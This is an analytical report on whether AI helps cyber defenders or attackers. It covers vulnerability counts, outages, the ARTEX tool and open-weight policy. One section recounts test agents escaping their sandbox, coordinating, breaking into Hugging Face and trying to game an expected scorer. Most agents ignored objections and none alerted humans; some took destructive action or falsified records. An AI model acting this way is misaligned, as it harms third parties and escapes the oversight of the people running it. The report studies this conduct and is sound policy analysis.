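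Google's Big Sleep is an AI agent that searches for unknown flaws in widely used software. In November 2024 Google announced the agent's first real-world find, a flaw in the database program SQLite. The developers fixed it the day they received the report, before the faulty code reached an official release. In July 2025 Google said that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, known only to attackers who were about to use it. This is among the most direct reported cases of defenders using AI to stop attackers, although the public has only Google's account of it. A month later Google announced a first batch of 20 flaws that Big Sleep had found in open-source software.

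Anthropic's Project Glasswing is far larger. In April 2026 the company gave organisations that secure critical software access to Claude Mythos, its most capable family of models for cybersecurity, so that they could search their own code before attackers had similar models. Anthropic also scans open-source programs and reports the flaws it finds to their maintainers. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports the results the company announced in October. Partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans had found 5,500 more by October. Over 33,000 of the total were of high or critical severity. By comparison, Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports just over 9,300 released patches. Only 33 organisations supplied the partner figures, and Anthropic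 thinks the true number of flaws could be at least five times higher.

Anthropic also publishes a ledger of findings, which seems to cover only its own scans of open-source software. VulnCheck, a firm that sells data on which vulnerabilities attackers use, has tracked the ledger since the spring. On 2 November it listed 37,966 findings, of which 7,349 were public and 217 were marked as fixed.

| | Found | Fixed | Share fixed |
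|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge, planted flaws | 54 | 43 | 80% |
| AI Cyber Challenge, real flaws | 18 | 11 patches supplied | 61% |
| Glasswing partners and Anthropic's scans, to October 2026 | about 135,000 | over 9,300 patches | about 7% |
| Anthropic's public ledger, 2 November 2026 | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |

The figures drop from the top of the table to the bottom because each repair outside the contest needs the attention of a maintainer who has other work, and many maintainers of open-source software are volunteers. In the contest, the organisers judged the patches and nobody had to install them.

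The last row probably makes Glasswing look worse than it is. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) presents the 217 fixes as the result of the whole project, which leaves out the partners' patches. The ledger's total apparently includes candidates that nobody has checked, and Anthropic updates the ledger only in occasional batches. VulnCheck itself traced 442 catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice the number the ledger marks as fixed. The trend is harder to excuse, because the ledger gained 11,813 findings but only 15 fixes between 8 September and 2 November.

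The ledger also held more than 1,600 duplicates by November, up from two in September. VulnCheck attributes them to delay, since the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to report the same flaw. They are also some evidence that automated tools tend to find the same flaws for everybody, which would favour defenders. However, much of the increase over those eight weeks is probably due to record-keeping.

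### More flaws, and how many of them attackers use

Security researchers record each publicly disclosed flaw in a shared catalogue as a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). The number of CVEs for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Lichtenberg cites a recount that found 17,049 entries in October, nearly four times as many as in October 2025. The number of flaws Microsoft fixed grew even faster. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* that Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,400 flaws, a record, up from about 170 a year earlier. In November Microsoft fixed more than 1,200, which Qualys puts at nearly 20 times the November 2025 figure.

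Josh Bressers of VulnCheck says AI is driving most of the growth. He is probably right, but nobody can confirm this from the catalogue because its entries don't record whether AI found the flaw. IBM counted a 578% increase in disclosures across Microsoft, Oracle, Chrome and Apache but declined to claim that AI had caused it. Changes in reporting also affect the counts. VulnCheck's report on the first half of 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), links part of an earlier rise in exploited flaws to companies that began cataloguing large numbers of flaws in add-ons for the website software WordPress.

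Most of the disclosed flaws never seem to hurt anyone. Of the year's 100,000, Bressers counts 1,363, or about 1.4%, that attackers are known to have used. Garrity looked separately at 1,061 flaws found with AI's help and confirmed that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, so they were no more likely to exploit AI-found flaws than others. He concluded that exploitation was not keeping pace with disclosure. In the first half of the year, VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of exploited ones, 10% more than in the previous six months, while disclosures grew by 45%.

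The November figures cast some doubt on that conclusion. If Bressers counted the same way Garrity did, the list grew by 868 flaws in about four and a half months, or roughly 190 a month, compared with 83 a month before July. The proportion stayed near 1.4% while the total grew much larger, so exploitation would have grown about as fast as disclosure. But the two counts may differ in what they include, and better detection could explain part of the rise.

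By contrast, the recount that Lichtenberg cites found little growth in the flaws that most urgently need patching, which it defined as those on the US government's list or with high odds of exploitation. But the government's list misses many exploited flaws. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against machines it leaves exposed to observe them, and the government had listed only 12 of those.

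The counts also don't show that the stock of flaws is running out. Many of the flaws AI finds are old, as one would expect if it were clearing a backlog. A steep rise in discoveries fits the early phase of Garfinkel and Dafoe's zero-day model, when attackers still gain from searching for flaws. But the rise would look the same if programmers were adding new flaws as fast as anyone removed the old ones.

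### The outages of 12 to 17 November 2026

In mid-November, several large American systems failed within six days, and people soon asked whether the rush to patch had caused the failures.

| Date | What failed | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365, for nearly 24 hours | A bug that arrived with a July update to network servers |
| 13 November | All departing US flights, for over four hours | Routine maintenance set off traffic that overwhelmed old routers |
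| 16 November | Access to accounts at Chase and Wells Fargo | Chase: a "technical issue" |
| 17 November | The classified internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Patches for flaws in PHP, a programming language |
| 17 November | Apple's iCloud and other services | A faulty internal update |

The NSA's failure is the only one that officials have publicly linked to flaws found with AI's help. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said on television that some systems, including the NSA's, had not come back up as expected after patches for PHP. Price and Claman (2026), in *Jay Clayton addresses concerns amid widespread tech outages*, report that he saw no signs of a cyberattack. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that AI had helped researchers find two critical flaws in PHP, which runs on roughly 70% of websites.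 On 21 October the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA told organisations to patch at once, or to take affected systems offline until they could.

In its statement, the NSA mentioned only "temporary degradation" during routine maintenance and said its critical work had continued. CBS's sources said the network was running again by the next day, but staff were still arriving in shifts because of fears that it couldn't handle everyone at once. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*, reported on 20 November that the problem seemed to be over.

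The other organisations gave explanations that didn't involve AI. Microsoft said its outage was "not related to cyber or AI", and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug in hardware on its own premises, according to Mother Jones. The aviation failure began with a contractor replacing copper wiring with fibre. Nobody has published evidence against these explanations, though companies have reasons to prefer mundane ones.

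Beyond that, the link is inferred. Stanciuc cites a Washington Sun report in which three unnamed people say that Wall Street executives and the NSA privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws had caused the outages. She notes that her own outlet had not verified it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence" that the incidents were connected, but also said that patches can cause short-term disruption. Both could be true, since separate organisations can break their own systems for similar reasons without a common event.

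The NSA case alone shows that a defender can lose the use of a system by repairing it too fast as well as too slowly. The simple picture of attackers against defenders leaves out the cost of repairing too fast. Finding flaws faster raises both risks unless testing also gets faster.

### Perlroth's "negative seven days"

Nicole Perlroth, who writes about cybersecurity, gave the most alarming reading of that week. In a 17 November post that NDTV reprinted, she accepted that bad updates had caused most of the trouble but argued that a period of "unprecedented technological instability" was beginning. She argued that AI lets attackers find and use flaws far faster than software makers can fix them, and said that powerful offensive tools such as ARTEX had reached criminals and weaker states. Her main evidence on speed was that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability had fallen to "negative seven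 days".

The figure comes from Mandiant, a security company that Google owns. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) gives it as an estimate and explains that attackers now routinely use a flaw before a patch is out. The count starts on the day the patch appears, so an attack one week earlier counts as minus seven. *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives earlier values of 63 days for 2018 and minus one for 2024.

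Mandiant averages only over flaws that it knows attackers have used, which leaves out the thousands that nobody attacked. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) covers 138 such flaws disclosed in 2023 and reports that attackers had used 97 of them before a patch existed. A mean also depends heavily on extreme cases. If attackers used five flaws 30 days before the patch and five others 16 days after it, the mean would be minus seven days, even though half the patches came out before the attacks.

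The number also doesn't measure AI's effect in 2026, because Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers investigations from January to December 2025, before Glasswing began. The report concludes that 2025 was not the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures.

VulnCheck's measures cover the more recent period and give a milder picture.

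| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Mandiant: mean time from patch to first exploitation | −1 day (2024) | −7 days (2025) |
| VulnCheck: median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| VulnCheck: exploited flaws that attackers used by the day of publication | 28.9% (2025) | 23.4% (first half of 2026) |
| Verizon: median time to patch a known exploited flaw fully | 32 days (2024) | 43 days (2025) |

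The median fell, but so did the share of flaws that attackers used by publication day. Attackers may therefore be getting faster at using announced flaws, rather than finding more unannounced ones before defenders do. Installing patches faster would help against announced flaws, but not when the attack precedes the patch. In those cases defenders need to find the flaw first, which is the purpose of Glasswing and Big Sleep. On this reading, Mandiant's number supports giving defenders better AI as much as it suggests that they are losing.

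### Is AI helping defenders more?

Anne Neuberger, who was deputy national security adviser under President Biden, told Reuters that AI helps attackers find and use vulnerabilities but is a more "valuable friend" to those who defend important networks, because it lets companies find ten times as many flaws. In Townhall's *Former National Security Official Offers Interesting Reason for Wave of Outages* (2026), she interprets the outages as a by-product of defenders trying to get ahead of attackers. She is now a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI.

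Neuberger and Perlroth both think that AI is uncovering flaws faster than before and that the resulting patches break things. They disagree about whether attackers or defenders are ahead, and neither has quite enough evidence. Perlroth's figure on speed predates the models she is worried about. Her claim that severe vulnerabilities have tripled may be true, but Lichtenberg could not confirm it from the public datasets. Neuberger's tenfold increase measures discovery, but defenders are doing badly at repairing flaws once they are found.

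On the whole, the record to November supports a cautious version of Neuberger's view. Garrity, though scornful of the publicity around Glasswing, also thinks stronger models will probably help defenders more than attackers for now. If AI had given attackers a decisive advantage, known exploitation should have grown much faster than disclosure, but even in the less comforting November count it grew only about as fast. Attackers can still do more harm even if exploitation grows more slowly than disclosure. Rapid7 (2026), another security vendor, found that confirmed exploitation of newly disclosed serious flaws had already doubled in 2025, from 71 to 146.

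The evidence also supports wide sharing less strongly than it may seem to. For much of the year, Anthropic restricted its strongest cyber models to vetted defenders, which may partly explain the low rate of exploitation. Garrity says the rate could change as such models become more widely available.

Neuberger's advice implies that finding flaws is not enough. She would start with water, hospitals and power, use AI to repair their code quickly, and build AI defences around systems that nobody can patch. The US government has been cutting CISA, one of the obvious candidates to do this work. The agency has lost more than 1,000 employees since the start of the Trump administration, Mother Jones reports.

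### Would provably secure code settle the matter?

Zuckerberg argues that AI will eventually make most of the world's code verifiably secure through formal verification, a decades-old method. People write a mathematical description of what a program must and must not do, and a computer checks a proof that the code complies. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs somebody tries, a proof covers every possible input. If the proof is sound and its assumptions hold, no attacker can find a flaw of the kind it excludes, however good the attacker's AI is.

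The method has remained rare because it takes so much labor. Its best-known success is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers announced their proof in 2009. The proof took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. At that rate, five million lines would take roughly 10,000 person-years. AI that writes proofs could greatly reduce that labor, and it is an unusually safe job to give an AI system because a computer can check a proof regardless of who wrote it. So the forecast is plausible for important programs that many people share.

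Finding and fixing flaws is harder when nobody has decided what a program should do. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes the results of Anthropic having Claude examine 25 large open-source projects, which together contain about five million lines of code. In one program, one setting required users to prove their identity with a certificate, while another silently turned that check off. The conflict had gone unnoticed for 21 years. Claude also found 162 combinations of settings that the software accepted but whose intended behavior wasn't explained in its documentation. Proving that code matches its specification doesn't settle how the software should behave in cases the specification doesn't cover.

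Anthropic argues more modestly from the same study that hunting for flaws one at a time never guarantees security, and that defenders should reduce the amount of code an outsider can reach. After Anthropic's report, the developers of OpenSSH, which people use to log in to distant computers, put about 20% of the program's code out of reach of anyone who hasn't logged in. This protects against both known and unknown flaws in that code, without requiring proof that the code is correct. Reducing exposed code may improve security more in the next few years than verification will.

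Owners also have to install verified programs. Replacing an old program with a verified one amounts to a very large patch, which needs the same testing and carries the same risk of breaking something else. The organisations that took 43 days to install an ordinary patch would not switch quickly, and some equipment can't run new software at all.

Even if defenders found and fixed every software flaw, attackers would have other ways in. Exploited flaws were the most common way into the networks that Mandiant investigated in 2025, but they accounted for only 32% of intrusions. Another 11% began with a phone call in which the attacker talked someone into granting access, and 6% with a deceptive email. A program proven to meet its specification can still let in an intruder who has persuaded an employee to hand over a password.

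## Who gets the capability first

Even if attackers and defenders end up with equally capable AI models, much depends on who had theirs first and what they did in the meantime. The defenders' head start is the time during which they have a capability that most attackers lack. A hospital that takes six weeks to install a patch can still be safe if attackers need six months to get a model that would find the flaw.

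### How long the head start lasts

The lag between closed and open-weight models is a rough measure of the head start, because a criminal can run an open-weight model without any developer watching. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. In July the UK government's AI Security Institute put the lag on cybersecurity tasks at four to seven months. A four-month lag means that the best open-weight models can now do roughly what the best closed model could do four months ago, not that they will have caught up in four months.

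The lag can overstate the head start, since attackers can misuse a closed model from the day it is released if they disguise their requests or steal a customer's account. It can also understate the head start, because criminals need time to turn a new model into a working tool. A defender who waits two months before trying a new model loses half of a four-month lead.

Four months is nearly three times Verizon's median of 43 days for fully patching a known exploited flaw, but that median excludes the time spent finding the flaw and writing the patch. Project Glasswing gives a better idea of how long the whole process takes. Six months after it began, most of the flaws it had found still had no released patch, and six months is already near the top of the AI Security Institute's range.

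Each new frontier model also starts a new round of repairs. If defenders need a year to repair the flaws one model finds, and a better model arrives every four months, their list of unrepaired flaws could grow even while they keep a constant lead in capability.

### Using the interval to adapt

The best-known case for using this interval is *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) by Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board. Once one developer has reached a capability, matching it gets cheaper, so more people can afford to. Keeping it from them permanently would require increasingly intrusive controls as the computing needed becomes more ordinary. Toner therefore wants governments and companies to treat the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer" and use it to strengthen society's defences.

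She takes a middle position between the advocates of sharing and their critics. She accepts that dangerous capabilities will spread but does not accept that their spread is harmless. On this view, a delay is only as useful as the preparation people do during it.

Delay and preparation can substitute for each other. Suppose that organisations have 6,000 urgent repairs to make and complete 1,000 a month. If they get a model four months before attackers do, 2,000 repairs will remain when attackers get it. Two more months would clear the list, and so would raising the rate to 1,500 a month. The faster rate is better because it also helps with the next model. But the money and new process it requires can take more than four months to arrive, in which case only delay is available.

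The weak point in Toner's case is that nobody in particular is responsible for adapting. A developer can announce that a capability is coming, but a small water company may reasonably not know what to do about it. Her approach also depends on an effective defence existing, which is more likely for software than for some other dangers.

### Marginal risk

Whether an open release shortens the head start depends on what attackers could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, which is the harm they add beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible. Their test has six steps:

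1. Identify the specific threat, including who would carry it out.
2. Establish how serious it already is without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Show how much the open model adds to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

For example, if attackers succeed 10% of the time with a search engine and a closed model, and 12% of the time with an open-weight model, the marginal risk is 2 percentage points. If defenders also use that model to strengthen their systems, and attacks then succeed only 8% of the time, the release has made people safer. The paper found that existing research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, was not good enough to establish the marginal risk.

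The test is useful because it rules out blaming an open model for something any search engine can do. However, it can miss harm that accumulates. If each of five releases adds 2 percentage points, each increase looks minor, but together they double the original 10%. Comparing each release only with the last one would miss this, so someone also has to compare it with a fixed earlier date.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

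In July 2026 the most capable attacker belonged to OpenAI, a leading AI company, which didn't know that it was attacking anyone. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access, but could install software through an internal service called Artifactory.

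According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble had begun two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in a training run couldn't reach a file it needed and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May agents had found a way through Artifactory to the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around then. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. Heavy traffic from the agents brought Artifactory down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed cyber testing on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

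OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents, many of them on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Late on 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these tasks started a new board in the rebuilt service and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

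Most of what outsiders know about the board comes from two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the board by 13 July and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available with safeguards.

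Within hours, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the published description of the test and inferred that a scorer would examine their transcripts and reject flags obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version had no such check, so submitting the calculated flags would have earned full marks. Instead, hundreds of agents looked for ways to deceive the scorer they expected. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to try to find out how that scorer worked.

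| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July | Agents take over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service, and use it as a base |
| 10 July | An agent finds exposed Hugging Face credentials on the internet and shares them |
| 11 July | Agents read files on Hugging Face's servers and then run their own commands there |
| 12 July | Agents reach several more of its systems; many agents, including the main coordinators, stop running at once |
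| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | An internal alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling part of one server to having administrative access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets it hosts.

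### Cooperation and objections among the agents

OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but they divided the work among themselves. One agent with a large computing budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and began assigning tasks. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all assignments. Other agents searched for credentials, built tools or recruited volunteers for experiments. Several agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results might help the others. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began signing important messages cryptographically.

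The cooperation often broke down. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to wait. One proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and then proceeded. Still, Wijk and colleagues think the group reached results that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. A large group might therefore reach a dangerous level of capability earlier than a single agent would, so an estimate of a head start based on tests of one agent at a time could be wrong.

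Some agents objected. OpenAI quotes one that called the intrusion "clearly unethical" in its reasoning and declined to take part. OpenAI also reports that a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. One agent asked whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, but dropped the idea when another vetoed it as social engineering. But the objections rarely changed much. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase joined the attack. One agent paused because it had no authority to attack Hugging Face, then resumed when another posted a "GO".

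No agent alerted a human. In roughly 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six cases where an agent considered it. In some of these, the agent reasoned that reporting wasn't its task or that it had no way to do so.

The details of these findings are less certain than the broad outline, which the message board, the transcripts and Hugging Face's own logs all support. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained records that agents had falsified in experiments.

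### Why Hugging Face used an open-weight model

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it, when an AI system that sorts security alerts flagged a suspicious combination of signals. Staff then had to reconstruct what the attacker had done. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried frontier models through commercial services. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

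The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 attacker actions between 9 and 13 July. GLM-5.2 also helped decipher most of the encrypted material the agents had left behind. Hugging Face estimated that AI let the team do in hours what would usually take days.

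This is a real example of wide access helping a defender. The attacking models had reduced safeguards, while the defender's best tools blocked its requests. An open-weight model removed that disadvantage and kept the stolen credentials in the logs on the company's systems. Even a closed service that accepted the requests would have had to receive those credentials.

Still, the model's role was narrower than Zuckerberg suggests when he writes that Hugging Face relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities. Hugging Face disclosed that it used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack, but didn't credit the model with the repairs. The investigation also came after the agents had got in. It is also unclear how much of the attack Hugging Face stopped. Activity had fallen sharply before the final lockout because many agents stopped together on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues think some outside process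 probably killed those runs.

Hugging Face says the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises vetting a capable self-hosted model before an emergency. A developer could also have solved the refusal problem by recognising Hugging Face as a legitimate defender. OpenAI later did so by adding the company to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, according to updates to its first statement (OpenAI, 2026).

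Defenders had no head start over the research model, because OpenAI had not released it and nobody outside the company could have used it to prepare. The company planned to measure the danger first and choose safeguards for release later, but outsiders were exposed to the danger during the measurement. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable capabilities soon. If the AI Security Institute's figure for how far open models lag applied to the research model, that would happen between November 2026 and February 2027. It might take longer, because researchers usually compare open-weight models with public models, and an unreleased model can be further ahead.

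### ARTEX

ARTEX is an example of a convenient tool that attackers got at almost the same time as everyone else. It is an open-source program for penetration testing, in which a security specialist tries, with permission, to break into a client's systems. ARTEX connects to AI models from other developers and directs them as agents, and has no model of its own.

On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned that criminals had been using ARTEX since at least August against targets in finance, government, health care, energy and other sectors. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that states have used it too, and that Microsoft attributed an attack on the software company ConnectWise to Chinese state-backed actors. The FBI said that some intrusions went from first targeting a victim to privileged access in under three hours. These were the faster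 cases, but even a week would be much less time than most organisations take to patch.

The alert also covers attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet by early November, and the total is probably much higher. Some of the panels may belong to legitimate testers.

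Infosecurity Magazine (2026) and Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, report that the ConnectWise attack enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants, meaning customers whose systems could be reached through the backup service. This doesn't establish that the attackers entered or stole from all of them. Greig describes the attack without giving the number of tenants, and ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026) doesn't mention the attack.

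The sources also disagree about the release date. Infosecurity Magazine and Stanton say July, while Greig says August. Criminals adopted the tool within two months if it was released in July, or in less than a month if it was released in August. Either way, many defenders would not have finished installing an ordinary patch by then.

The developer said the tool was only for authorised tests and took it down in October. By then other people had made copies, modified versions and a commercial edition, so taking it down did little to limit its use. The same would be true if a developer released an open-weight model and later withdrew it.

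ARTEX is weaker evidence against open-weight models than it may look, because it also works with Claude and GPT. The FBI found that attackers mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, because they were capable and cheap and showed no noticeable guardrails when users described the work as penetration testing. Greig also reports that Amazon found groups stealing credentials for AI services and using them to pay for further thefts. A closed model with lax safeguards, or a stolen account, can therefore serve the same purpose as downloaded weights. To measure what the weights added, as Kapoor and colleagues propose, investigators would have to compare attacks that used them with similar attacks through commercial services.

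The ARTEX tool illustrates the problem of many targets. According to the FBI, it is particularly good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old internal applications. The owners of such systems may be the last to hear about a new AI model, even if a bank or a technology company had it months before the attackers did. There is no evidence that ARTEX caused the November outages, and an FBI official told ABC News that it appeared unconnected.

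### Gated access and early checkpoints

Under gated access, the provider judges the person making the requests instead of each request. This addresses the problem at Hugging Face, where attack code looked the same whether an investigator or a criminal submitted it. OpenAI has a gated programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, and it plans to widen access and loosen the cyber restrictions on its models through its Daybreak programme.

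The timing of the vetting matters because a company that discovers an intrusion on a Saturday can't wait until Monday for someone to review its application. Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme only after the attack, when it no longer needed help with the most urgent work. Programmes like these will therefore mainly protect organisations that enrol in advance. Those are likely to be the better-prepared ones, and the owner of the neglected supplier portal probably won't be among them.

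Developers could reach such owners indirectly by admitting the firms that write their software or manage their security. But each new user adds an account that someone could steal, and ARTEX's users already steal accounts. A programme with 50,000 members would protect far more people than one with 50, but it would be harder to supervise and only as secure as its most careless member. Gating also lets a private company decide who counts as a defender, which some advocates of open models find objectionable in itself.

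Zuckerberg's proposal to give the US government unfinished checkpoints would begin the head start earlier. Suppose officials received a model two months before its public release, and open-weight models matched it four months after release. Officials would then have six months to repair critical systems instead of four, which is 50% longer, and the release would not be delayed.

The Hugging Face incident is a reason for caution about this plan. The model that did most of the damage was an internal research prototype, which OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards to find out what it could do. A government agency searching for flaws would want to run a checkpoint in much the same way, so it would need a better sandbox than OpenAI's and staff who would stop a suspicious run. OpenAI has since said that its agents were far less likely to compromise infrastructure when it tested them with the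 instructions and controls of its public product. It also says that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Officials could adopt such monitoring from the start, but each additional copy of a powerful model would still need protection from theft.

Early access also helps only if the government passes on what it finds. Intelligence agencies sometimes keep a flaw secret to use against foreign targets, and a checkpoint would give them more flaws to keep secret unless the arrangement required disclosure. The proposal covers only the models of cooperating American labs, so it gives nobody advance notice of a model that a foreign developer releases directly to the public.

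### Limits on open release

Limiting open releases would lengthen defenders' head start by slowing attackers. In the mildest version, a developer first offers a model through a monitored service, then publishes the weights some months later, once defenders have had time to use it. A stricter version would withhold the weights of models above a certain level of ability in cyberattacks.

However, the head start ends when the first developer releases a comparable model. If five developers wait a year and a sixth publishes after four months, attackers wait only four months. A rule that bound only American companies would have left the attackers with their preferred DeepSeek models and Hugging Face with its Chinese model, so the main effect might have been to make both sides more dependent on foreign developers. A delay works much better if the leading developers in several countries agree to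 it, but so far they have had strong commercial reasons not to.

Limits also hurt defenders in ways that gated access doesn't fully fix. Some can't send confidential logs to an outside company, even if its model wouldn't refuse the task. Others need a tool that keeps working if the provider has an outage or cancels their account. An older open-weight model may be enough for them, since reading an attacker's logs is generally easier than carrying out the attack. If so, a delay of a few months would hurt defenders less than a permanent ban, while still giving them some time to make repairs.

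The argument became more specific in September 2026, when Anthropic published a report on GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to the model that Hugging Face had used. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells closed models that compete with GLM, and Hugging Face turned to GLM after Anthropic's models refused its requests. That is a good reason to want outside researchers to repeat Anthropic's tests, but a competitor is also likely to have the skill and motive to find real problems.

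Open-model advocates can point to the July incident in reply. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in OpenAI's statement that AI safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". His company hosts open models, so he isn't neutral either. His point is strongest for defenders who have the staff and hardware to run a large model during an emergency, as Hugging Face did. A clinic with one part-time technician gains little from permission to download GLM-5.3 and would benefit more if a security firm had tested its systems before the weights came out.

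Closed models can also help attackers who steal an account or disguise a request, so a test showing that GLM-5.3 can help an attacker would not settle the dispute. The dispute depends on how much more attackers achieve with the open weights than with closed models, and how much defenders would lose without the open weights. Hugging Face provides one clear case of what defenders would lose. To measure what attackers gain, investigators would need to know which models the attackers in the ARTEX cases ran on their own machines and which they reached through a provider that could have cut them off.

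## Biological attack, fraud and persuasion

Software defenders can share a single repair. There is no similar fix for a new disease, because doctors have to protect each person separately, or for fraud, because a swindler can approach each victim in private. Good AI has to work through other defences in these fields, some much slower than others.

### From outbreak to vaccine

Someone trying to start an epidemic might need to succeed only once, since a contagious disease spreads on its own. Defenders have to notice the outbreak, then design, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine or drug. During the Covid-19 pandemic, these stages took a long time even though governments treated the work as an emergency.

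| Stage | Date | Days after the genome's publication |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese authorities report a cluster of pneumonia cases | 31 December 2019 | −11 |
| Scientists publish the virus's genome | 11 January 2020 | 0 |
| Moderna and US government scientists settle on a vaccine design | 13 January 2020 | 2 |
| First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 16 March 2020 | 65 |
| Pfizer and BioNTech begin their main trial | 27 July 2020 | 198 |
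| First results of that trial | 9 November 2020 | 303 |
| The UK authorises the Pfizer vaccine | 2 December 2020 | 326 |
| The world passes a billion doses | 24 April 2021 | 469 |

An AI system that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of 326. Pfizer's main trial took 105 days to produce its first results, largely because researchers had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease, a wait that better AI can't shorten. AI might help more before an outbreak. Moderna's two-day design depended on years of research into related viruses, and AI could speed up similar research on other viruses.

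In 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccine development, set a goal of having a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. Pfizer's main Covid-19 vaccine trial alone took longer than that to report. Meeting the goal would require testing prototype vaccines in advance, and probably authorising emergency use on less evidence. Distribution would take additional time. At the end of 2021, a year after the first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

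If cases kept doubling every ten days, 100 cases would become about 100,000 in 100 days. People therefore need defences that work before a vaccine exists, such as protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and the cleaner indoor air that Buterin recommends. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University wants more money for vaccine research and hospital preparedness, whether the next pandemic is natural or deliberate (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

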